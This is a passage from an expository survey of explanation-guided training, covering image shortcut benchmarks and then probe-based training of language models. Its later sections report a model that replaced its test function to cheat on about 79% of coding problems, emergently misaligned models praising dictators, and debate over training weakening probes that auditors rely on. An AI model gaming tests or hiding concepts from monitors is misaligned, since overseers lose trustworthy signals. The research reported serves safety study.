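The fourth condition failed when Hase and Bansal planted a shortcut by making a second pair of numbers give the same answer as the correct pair throughout the training data. Even when every retrieved explanation named only the correct pair, the model scored about 75%, roughly what it would get by using both pairs. A person can easily tell from the explanation which numbers to count, but the model received it as two more numbers at the end of a list, and the training labels gave it no reason to treat them as an instruction. The gradient penalty avoids this difficulty because its designers decided in advance that "irrelevant" means the slope should be zero.

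Hase and Bansal then tried retrieval on three existing collections of text with written explanations and found no statistically significant gain on any of them. On TACRED, where the task is to identify how two people or things in a sentence are related, explanations added at most 0.6 points, while doubling the number of labelled sentences from 5,000 to 10,000 added 1.3 points.

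## Whether guided training changes what a network relies on

To test whether guided training changes a network's behaviour as well as its maps, researchers need a shortcut they can remove at test time and a measure that doesn't use the network's explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues ran such a test in 2026. They also compared penalties on explanations with editing the training images, a simpler way to use the same rationale masks.

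### A benchmark with three shortcuts

The task was to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. Dembinsky and colleagues pasted each item onto a CIFAR-10 photograph at a random size, angle and position, so they could use its exact outline as the mask. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a background whose subject tended to match the class, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. It matched just as often in one test set, but was random in another, where it matched in only 10% of images.

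The researchers trained a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. To each network's loss they added one of four terms from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), multiplied by a strength λ.

| Objective | Extra term in the loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The label error on a copy of the image that shows only the clothing, on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for favouring any class on a copy in which a disc covers the clothing |
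| Invariance | The share of the gradient map that lies outside the clothing |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the gradient map and the mask |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty alter the inputs without computing an explanation, while Invariance and Alignment constrain the attributions. Suppose an image has three pixels, two on the clothing and one on the coloured square, and the gradient map gives them 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Invariance is then 0.4 and Alignment is 0.41. If the map were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Invariance would still be 0.4, but Alignment would fall to 0.27, because it is also lower when the map covers the clothing evenly. Both terms depend only on the map's proportions, so a network can't lower them by shrinking all its gradients, as it can with the original gradient penalty.

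Apart from accuracy, the study used three measures. The first is behavioural:

foreground preference = accuracy on clothing-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images

A network that correctly labels 50% of the clothing-only images and 90% of the shortcut-only images scores −40 points, so it relies mainly on the shortcut.

The second, importance mass, measures plausibility as the share of the attribution that falls on the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues calculated it for six attribution methods, including the gradient map used in training.

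The third measures fidelity. Like the patch-blanking test of transformer maps, it removes pixels in both orders, here in n steps with more weight on the early ones:

DDS = Σ (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

M_i is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps of removing the highest-ranked pixels, and 0 if not. L_i is defined the same way for the lowest-ranked pixels. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If removing the highest-ranked quarter changes the answer, but the answer stays the same for two steps of removing the lowest-ranked pixels, the score is 1.42.

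### Better behaviour and better maps came from different objectives

Altering the inputs raised average accuracy under random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points. Constraining the attributions increased importance mass by up to 14 points on average, but raised that accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise it.

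Nearly all the benefit of altering the inputs came from Sufficiency, while Uncertainty rarely helped. Sufficiency worked best against the coloured square and backgrounds that strongly predicted the class, because showing only the clothing removes both. It helped less against the tint, which also covers the clothing. No objective helped much when the data had no shortcut. The transformer gave similar results, but without guidance it already did better than the ResNet18, so it had less room to improve.

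Foreground preference also rose most clearly with Sufficiency. This result is weaker than it looks, because the clothing-only test images have the same format as the copies that Sufficiency adds to training. A network could do better on them partly because it saw clothing on a plain background in training. The accuracy gain doesn't have this problem, since it was measured on images with ordinary backgrounds.

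The gains in plausibility were largest for the gradient map and two closely related methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They were smaller and less consistent for three methods that change the input and observe how the output changes (occlusion, LIME and SHAP). If the networks had come to depend on the clothing, we would expect these three methods to show that dependence too.

Fidelity did not track accuracy or plausibility. Invariance and Alignment sometimes raised fidelity for the ResNet18's gradient-based maps. Sufficiency often lowered fidelity. On the strongest background shortcut, Sufficiency improved both accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods.

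Fidelity can drop even when the training has worked. An unguided network that relies on the coloured square changes its prediction as soon as the square is removed, so a map that marks the square scores very well. A network that recognises a coat from its whole outline may keep its prediction until much of the coat is removed, which lowers the score of even an accurate map. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest another cause, that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

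### How the penalty strength affects the reported gains

In their main results, Dembinsky and colleagues write that, for each objective and dataset, they tried five values of λ, kept the one with the highest test accuracy under random shortcuts, and reported the gain on the same test images. In an appendix, they write instead that they tuned λ on validation data.

This selection inflates the gains. Suppose an objective has no effect, and the result for each λ varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five independent results will then be about 1.2 points too high on average. Averaging over datasets doesn't remove this bias, because it is upward for every dataset. Part of the 1.6-point gain from constraining attributions could therefore be due to chance.

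The error is probably not large, though. The researchers selected λ in the same way for the data without a shortcut and found no noteworthy gain. All four objectives also had the same five chances, so selection can't easily explain why Sufficiency did so much better than the others. Selection may have put the combination of all four at a disadvantage, because the combination reused the values chosen for each objective separately instead of having its own search. The combination helped in some cases with the coloured square, but it often lost more accuracy than the single objectives when the shortcut still worked.

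### Better-placed attributions on X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues had already found, in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), that maps and accuracy can improve separately. They began by assuming that a network with well-placed attributions would generalise better. They trained networks on two sets of chest X-rays in which a shortcut usually predicted the disease, then tested them on X-rays where the relation was reversed.

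In the first set, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was the imaging centre that supplied the X-ray. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. Overlap compares the most highlighted pixels of the gradient map with the mask, and is 1 for a perfect match.

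| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Original gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff penalises differences between a network's activations for the full image and for a copy with scrambled surroundings. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing, while ActDiff had the best AUC and slightly less overlap than ordinary training. On hearts, scrambling the surroundings gave the highest AUC, though it varied a lot between runs, and did not improve the overlap.

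None of the methods came close to matching networks trained without the shortcut, which scored 0.93 on hearts and 0.76 on pneumonia. One reason may be that the shortcut was also inside the masks. For hearts, the mask was a circle that cut off only the edges of the X-ray, and the direction of the X-rays changes how the lungs themselves look. In artificial images where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, overlap and AUC did rise together. This agrees with the clothing benchmark, where masks helped most against shortcuts in a separate part of the image.

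### Combining objectives for questions about pictures

Ying and colleagues reported larger gains from the same four objectives. Their networks answered questions about pictures, the task on which Shrestha and colleagues had found that random regions worked as well as relevant ones. The shortcut was to guess the answer from the first few words of the question, which often predict it. Ying and colleagues changed this relation in one test set, on which ordinarily trained networks scored 36.8%. The table shows the gain on that test set for CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the network's explanations and the human ones, multiplied by 100.

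| Training | Gain in accuracy (points) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 28.8 |
| Alignment | 4.8 | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency | 4.1 | 16.3 |
| Sufficiency with random regions | 2.3 | 17.3 |
| Invariance | 2.1 | 28.6 |
| Uncertainty | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| All four | 7.0 | 22.7 |

The four separate gains add up to 12.5 points, so the objectives' effects must largely overlap. Showing the network random parts of the picture, which requires no annotation, produced more than half of the gain from Sufficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues leave training on uninformative masks to future work, so such masks could also account for some of their 4.8 points.

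The combination passes the test that earlier methods failed. With random annotations, it scored 33.3%, 3.5 points below ordinary training, so its gain depended on the content of the masks. It also improved on ordinary training by 2.5 to 3.1 points on two collections of real photographs. With LXMERT, a stronger pretrained network, the gain was smaller, at 1.1 points.

It is less clear why Alignment helped so much here and so little with the clothing classifiers. The networks in *VisFIS* receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, so each attribution refers to a whole object. Since the shortcut was in the words, any pressure to use the relevant objects may also have drawn the network away from the shortcut. For the clothing classifiers, the shortcut and the real feature were both in the image.

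The most accurate networks had less plausible explanations than ordinary networks did. Ying and colleagues examined four million individual answers and found that plausibility predicted whether an answer was right only if the explanation also had high fidelity. Answers whose explanations scored highest on both were right about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for those with high fidelity but the lowest plausibility. When fidelity was low, plausibility made essentially no difference. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a plausible map is a good sign only if it describes the network correctly.

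### Flat at the training points, steep in between

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, offer a reason why a network trained with a gradient penalty can still rely on a shortcut. The penalty acts only at the training examples, and a function can be flat at each of them and still change between them.

Suppose t measures how clearly a copyright tag shows in a photograph. In the training data, every horse has t = 1 and every other picture has t = 0. A network could compute

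f(t) = 2·ReLU(t − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(t − 0.75)

and answer "horse" when f is above 0.5. This function is 0 up to t = 0.25, climbs to 1 at t = 0.75 and stays there. Its slope is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1, so the gradient penalty on the tag is zero for every training picture. But the answer depends on nothing except the tag.

Strong weight decay would help, because a function that can't bend sharply must be nearly flat between two flat points. But it would also limit how sharply the network can respond to the horse.

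Heo and colleagues instead change the marked features during training and require the network to keep giving the correct label. If t can move by up to 1, a horse picture can have t = 0, which makes f = 0 and the answer wrong. The loss is then high until the network stops using the tag. The changes have to be large enough, because if t can move by only 0.2, f stays at 1 for the horses and the loss stays low even though the network still uses the tag.

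They support this with two theorems about Gaussian processes, a family of random functions that is easier to analyse than neural networks. With the gradient penalty, the output still changes with the shortcut by at least an amount proportional to r, a number that measures how quickly functions in the family tend to vary. With altered features, the change has an upper limit:

|f(s, t + δ) − f(s, t)| ≤ 2C · r · δ_max · f_max

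Here s is the real feature, δ_max is the largest possible change in the shortcut, and f_max is the largest output. C is the greatest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest input on which training has achieved a low loss. Training on a wide range of shortcut values makes C small, so r can stay large enough for the network to use the real feature.

The changes can be random, but this works poorly when the mask covers many pixels. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the correct output exactly, and one relevant feature equals it with an error of variance 1/K. Training a linear model with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, that weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but 0.1 with 90. The noise averages out over many features, so the model can still use their sum as a shortcut.

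Heo and colleagues therefore also searched for the most damaging change to the marked pixels, as in adversarial training. A third version calculates limits on the output that hold for every allowed change, but these limits can be very loose. For the function above, with t between 0 and 2, it gives limits of −2.5 and 3.5, although the output stays between 0 and 1. Heo and colleagues recommend this version only for small networks.

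The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group of test images. The digits are a harder variant of Decoy MNIST in which the misleading part fills half the image. The leaf images come from the study by Schramowski and colleagues, and the skin lesion images come from the study by Rieger and colleagues.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
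| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random changes | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Most damaging changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Calculated limits | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Most damaging changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Calculated limits and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On the digits, combining the methods nearly doubled the accuracy of either one alone, because each made up for the other's weakness. The gradient penalty alone made the slopes on the misleading half tiny, but they were still about a quarter as large as those on the digit, so it had flattened the digit as well. With the calculated limits alone, the slopes on the misleading half were only a twentieth as large as those on the digit, but they were much larger than under the gradient penalty.

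The leaf test favours methods that alter the background, because Heo and colleagues made it by replacing the background with a constant colour. For skin lesions, the best combination raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6% but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%, so a doctor might reasonably prefer the original network.

### Attention that only looks right

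A network can satisfy a penalty without changing what it relies on, and text classifiers show this most directly. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*) trained a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The penalty compared the attention weights in the model's last layer with the words annotators had marked as reasons for the label.

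The agreement between attention and the marked words rose from 35.6 to 78.6, on a scale where a random ranking of the words scores 50. Agreement changed little for two methods that trace each word's influence through all the layers, going from 59.0 to 64.5 for one and from 58.5 to 58.4 for the other. Training had changed the last layer's attention, but the lower layers still combined information from the other words much as before.

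Accuracy on other collections of reviews improved slightly, mostly because fewer training runs turned out badly. The model's reliance on the marked words hardly changed, so a change in reliance can't have caused the improvement.

Ferreira and colleagues then required the explanation penalty to stay below a low limit, and calculated it from attention combined across all layers, which made it harder to satisfy superficially. This time, the attributions from the other methods also shifted strongly towards the marked words. But the model's F1 score fell by about 3 points on reviews like those in training and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other collections, because the unmarked words had been useful.

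In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models on 14 tasks with a similar penalty on attention. The average score improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. The best result came from BERT, an older model, whose score rose by 14% on recognising arguments about topics absent from its training data. The three newer models had no reliable gain on that task.

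*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. Guiding attention raised the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.84 on English posts and from 0.83 to 0.85 on posts that mix Hindi and English. The table has no error bars, and Kamp and colleagues' results suggest that gains of this size can easily become losses with another model or task.

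### Masks from a general-purpose program

To avoid drawing masks by hand, some engineers use a general segmentation program, which outlines objects without knowing the task. *From Attribution to Action*, by Hong, Chen and colleagues, shows examples in which one such program, SAM, outlined a dog's surroundings instead of the dog. The paper also proves that a mask omitting relevant features can raise the lowest error a classifier could achieve.

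They trained classifiers on eight sets of photographs, using Grad-CAM maps as the explanation and several kinds of mask. In their table, training with SAM's masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets compared with the same training without guidance, although they write that masks from outside the network improved performance. The largest drop was 2.9 points and the largest gain was 2.7. Using each pixel's brightness as the mask, which has nothing to do with the task, gave higher accuracy than SAM's masks on six of the eight sets.

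Hong and colleagues' own method, ALIGN, trains a second network to draw the masks. It rewards a mask if the classifier is confident about the correct class when given only the part the mask selects, but not when given only the rest. ALIGN improved accuracy on six of the eight datasets. When they trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another, ALIGN beat all four alternatives in eight of twelve cases.

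These masks contain no human judgement beyond the labels, so the information argument from the previous section applies. If the classifier recognises horses by a tag, the best mask under this reward covers the tag, so the guidance would strengthen the shortcut. Hong and colleagues did not test ALIGN on a planted shortcut.

### Refitting the last layer instead

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the real feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures whose background always matched the bird. On test pictures with mixed backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same networks scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of networks trained on grey backgrounds.

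A simple last layer shows how this can happen. Let b be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let g be 1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for grey. If the last layer computes b + 2g and answers "waterbird" when the result is positive, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified, while a waterbird on grey scores 1 and is classified correctly. The earlier layers have recognised the bird in both cases, so only the weight on the background needs to change.

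Kirichenko and colleagues therefore refit only the last layer, on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. This takes minutes on one graphics processor and uses no masks or explanations. They report that it matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests of this kind. Like the repair in activation space that Anders and colleagues tried on skin lesions, the method can use only what the network has already learned. It had trouble when the shortcut was a simple handwritten digit that always agreed with the label and the real feature was a small photograph of a car or truck.

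Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the network remains susceptible to the shortcut.

Refitting the last layer requires images in which the shortcut fails. Dembinsky and colleagues used such images to choose λ, and Heo and colleagues used them to choose their settings for the digits. An engineer with enough of these images could refit the last layer instead, so guided training should have to beat that method as well as ordinary training. Masks have a clearer advantage when no such images exist, as with the skin photographs that never show a plaster beside a cancer, but the engineer then also has no direct way to choose λ or to check that the repair worked.

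## Language models trained with signals from their own internals

The penalties in the last two sections act on attributions to parts of the input. With a language model, engineers often care about a property that no single part of the input contains, such as whether a claim in the model's answer is true. Researchers can use a probe to look for such properties in the model's activations, and some have used the probe's output to train the model.

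### A decision boundary in activation space

A linear probe takes the activations h from one layer, multiplies them by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Researchers fit the probe's weights w and bias b on labelled examples, such as toxic and harmless replies, and leave the language model unchanged. The probability is 0.5 where w·h + b = 0, so the probe's decision boundary is a hyperplane in the space of activations h. With w = (1, 2) and b = −3, a reply with activations (1, 2) scores 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, which gives an 88% probability that it is toxic. A reply with activations (1, 0.5) scores −1, which gives a probability of 27% and puts it on the harmless side of the boundary.

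The most direct way to use the probe in training is to add its output to the loss:

total loss = L_text + λ·p(h)

L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the training text badly. Backpropagation passes through the probe and adjusts the model's weights so that the activations move towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary. Training against a probe can make it stop detecting what it was built to detect, because the activations can cross the boundary while the model's behaviour stays the same.

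Reinforcement learning can use the probe without differentiating it. The model writes several replies, the probe scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two replies, and an accuracy probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of the better reply is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2, so a step of size 1 raises that reply's probability from 50% to 55%. This calculation uses the probe's scores but not its slope. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 review by a researcher at the group Aether, points out that none of the reinforcement learning methods now in wide use for language models needs to differentiate the probe.

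Researchers can also use a probe to select training data. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and the probe's scores can determine which is which.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

A different approach removes a concept's direction from the activations during training, so that the model has to learn without it. The usual test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour well beyond that task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original example, where Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same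 code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It removes the unwanted direction throughout training, so the weights adapt while the direction is missing. The projection it uses is almost the same as the one Anders and colleagues used to repair image classifiers after training.

A toy model shows why that could help. Suppose the tendency to give bad medical advice is n + r, where n is active only on medical questions and r, a general recklessness, is active on all questions. Training raises the sum from 0 to 2. Both terms help equally, so each rises to 1, and the model becomes reckless on every subject. If we remove r during training, changing it no longer affects the loss, so it stays at 0 and n rises to 2. The model then learns to give bad medical advice without becoming reckless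 on other subjects. This works only if the model has something like n to use instead.

Neel Nanda, who worked on CAFT, wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that the approach "seems to somewhat work". Nadaf tested the same idea separately on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. To find the unwanted directions, Nadaf gave the model identical replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt had described the speaker. Nadaf then removed the four main directions of this difference while fine-tuning the model on bad advice in one field.

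In the table, broad misalignment is the share of coherent but clearly harmful answers to 83 unrelated questions. Narrow behaviour measures how well the model learned the bad advice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Removed during fine-tuning | Broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 0.90 |
| Persona directions, from the activations | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| The same number of random directions, from the activations | 27.5% | not given |
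| Persona directions, from the weight updates | 26.6% | 0.82 |

The persona directions clearly matter, since removing random ones had no effect, although Nadaf did not match the two for how much of the model's activity they carried, and the random ones may have carried less. But the fine-tuned model had also failed to learn the bad advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers either, so by these two measures the intervention had the same result as not training at all. In the toy model's terms, Nadaf's model may have had no n. The measurement can't confirm this, because Nadaf scored both measures on the same alignment scale, and anything that makes all answers more responsible lowers both.

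When Nadaf trained the model normally and removed the directions only as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by about a third. Removing them from the weight updates during training had no effect on misalignment, although that experiment trained fewer parts of the model.

The effect also depends on the sign of the intervention. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied a similar direction in a model with 32 billion parameters and found that its role depended on the fine-tuning method. According to Nadaf, they also pushed a smaller model away from the persona during training, and broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, though this was a single run. Their explanation is that the model learns to compensate. Suppose fitting the data requires a recklessness of 1, and the engineer adds s to the amount the model supplies. Training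 settles where the two add up to 1. With s = −1, the model learns to supply 2, and it continues to do so after the engineer stops intervening. With s = +1, it learns to supply nothing, so adding an unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning it.

### Rewarding corrections with a probe on a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Checking claims is expensive because it takes a person or a strong model with web search. The researchers had a set of claims checked once, trained probes to predict the verdicts, and used the probes as a cheaper source of reward.

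Their model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, with 12 billion parameters. The questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, supplied the verdicts. The method works as follows:

1. One probe finds each checkable claim in an answer, and another estimates whether it is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the new wording.
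3. Two more probes grade the result, one for retractions and one for corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning makes well-graded retractions and corrections more likely. The reward also depends on whether the wording is legible and on topic.

These probes are slightly more complex than linear probes because they use attention to combine activations from several words. During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the text written by the model being trained, and the grading probes use the frozen copy's activations. The model being trained can therefore change its reward only by changing its text.

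The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Ten of those 58 points came from training, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the first place. Placing corrections inside the answer as the model wrote it made its later claims more accurate, which added 35 points, and the corrections themselves added 13. The system wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to pick the best.

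Training explains only part of the improvement. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, the untrained model already gained 24.9 points from having corrections placed in its answers. The clearest effect of training is the ten-point fall in original errors, which was a side effect because the reward covered only what the model did about flagged claims. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the fall did not come from saying less.

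Scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by at most one point. The score on the tenth, the general knowledge test MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, even though the method is meant to make a model more factual.

The probes were useful partly because they were cheap. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, while having Gemini check everything would have cost about $344,000. The probes also chose better corrections than Gemma did when asked to grade its own, with a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher when there were 256 candidates per error. This comparison favours the probes, because they had learned from Gemini's verdicts and Gemma had not. A small text classifier trained on the same verdicts would be a fairer comparison. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends comparing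 any new probe with such a classifier.

The new information here came from Gemini and its web searches, as it came from people's masks in the image experiments. The probes could pass this information on using little compute because Gemma's activations already contained signs of which claims were doubtful.

The grading probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 corrections, and the success rates were essentially the same whether the activations came from the original model or the trained one. They ran this comparison once. Gemini both supplied the training verdicts and judged the final answers, so any systematic mistakes would affect both, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

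### A probe against cheating on code

*Steering RL Training* (2025) tested a probe on a task where the outcome is easier to verify. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, earned a reward for solving programming problems, but the researchers left a loophole that let it replace the function testing its code. Without a countermeasure, the trained model cheated on about 79% of problems.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct solution, whenever a probe flagged cheating. The cheating rate fell to 0% in all three runs, as measured by the real tests rather than the probe. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. With a monitor whose verdicts were correct except for 10% flipped at random, instead of the probe, the cheating rate averaged 15%.

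Random errors in the monitor still leave the model a reason to cheat. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1. On a problem the model can't solve, cheating also earns 1 but loses 1 in the 90% of cases where the monitor catches it, so its average reward is 0.1. An honest failure earns nothing and loses 1 in the 10% of cases where the monitor wrongly flags it, so its average reward is −0.1, less than for cheating. The probe's errors may have followed a more helpful pattern. The researchers suggest that it might have detected early signs of cheating, but they did not confirm this.

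### Whether a probe survives being used

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two ways of training with a probe and tested how well probes worked afterwards. Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, replied to toxic comments from an online collection, and a separate text classifier labelled which replies were toxic. Each probe was a linear classifier on the model's 20th layer, trained on 500 examples.

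In the preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The probe labelled the least toxic reply as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, and DPO then trained the model on these pairs. In a comparison, the text classifier chose the pairs instead of the probe. In the supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict toxic comments, with the probe's output as a penalty in the loss. An engineer might do this so that a model learns the information in unfiltered web text without its tone.

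The table shows the percentage of toxic replies to 100 new comments and the AUC of three kinds of probe after training. Held-out probes were fitted before training but were not used in it. Refitted probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
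| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic. Wehner and Fritz conclude that preference training (DPO) with probes kept toxicity detectable, while supervised fine-tuning made it slightly harder to detect with the probe used in training. That probe's AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, and a refitted probe recovered all of the loss. They suggest that DPO preserves the signal because the model must still distinguish the two replies in each pair.

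A probe can perform worse in use than its AUC suggests, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two toxic replies score 0.9 and 0.8 and two harmless ones score 0.3 and 0.2. If training lowers these scores to 0.4, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05, the AUC is still 1, but a monitor that raises an alarm at 0.5 would miss both toxic replies. Wehner and Fritz believe something like this happened and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

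The model trained without any probe has the lowest scores in the table. Its refitted probes reached only 0.770, so leaving internals out of training did not preserve the probes' accuracy. But every figure comes from one run of a small model. With 100 test comments, each toxicity rate has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the drop from 38% to 35% could easily be due to chance. Toxicity is also obvious from the text, and Wehner and Fritz point out that probes should be more useful for behaviour such as deception, which they did not test.

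### The dispute of February 2026

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published around the time of *Features as Rewards*, argues more broadly that engineers should use interpretability tools to decide what a model learns from each training example. The company has a commercial interest in this approach, as its *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises Silico, a platform for building models this way.

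Many people in AI safety objected. They call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", after a 2025 post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. They mainly argue that auditors need a test that was not used in training. If engineers train only on a model's behaviour, an auditor can still check its written reasoning and its activations. If they also train on the activations, a clean result there may mean only that the model was trained to produce it. One critic, commenting on Nanda's post, added that AI companies tend to use a method that works unless someone has shown that it does harm, and that this wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who suspect harm.

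Goodfire acknowledges this tension and proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step. An audit happens once before release, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire concedes that this solution is hypothetical and that the tools may rely on the same assumptions about how models store concepts, which would limit their independence.

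Its other proposal is to avoid working against the training data. Suppose the training examples solve maths problems in pirate speech, and the engineer wants the model to learn only the maths. Goodfire says that removing the pirate direction from each weight update fails, because pirate speech still lowers the training loss, so the model learns another way to produce it. Nadaf's result for weight updates fits this. Goodfire says that better algorithms exist but does not describe them in detail. It cites concept ablation fine-tuning as an inspiration.

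Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, agrees with Goodfire on this principle. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest path, so the intervention has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well in training. If the model can also do well in an acceptable way, getting around the intervention only has to be harder than learning that alternative. Correcting a false claim is probably one such alternative, since a model can usually retract what it doesn't know.

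Nanda argues more broadly that the dispute is about facts nobody has established. All training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and it is not obvious that text-based measures are safe and activation-based ones are not. It is also unclear how much would be lost if these methods made interpretability less useful for auditing models, because it has not yet proved itself for that purpose. Nanda thinks researchers should study the effects of these methods, but does not say that companies should use them on their most capable models.

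Nanda is more worried about probes that engineers refit repeatedly during training than about frozen ones. A frozen probe puts pressure on one direction, so a new probe can probably still find the concept afterwards. Refitting moves the pressure to wherever the concept is still readable, and Nanda expects this would eventually make the concept unreadable to any probe. Another commenter replied that Nanda had given no clear reason to expect this. If a new probe can still find the concept after it has moved once, the same may be true the next time it moves.

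### Results since then

*Linear Probes Transfer* (October 2026) studied whether a probe trained on a base model works unchanged on two models that developers had made from it by further training. Probes transferred to the distilled models, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, even though the activations had rotated. This was ordinary training that did not use the probes. The study left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations were almost identical to the base model's (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). If the activations of Prasad and colleagues' model also changed this little, it is less surprising that their probes still worked, and their result may not hold for training that changes a model more.

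Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another study from Goodfire, compared several ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. They start from the standard formula for the best possible result of training on a reward r:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

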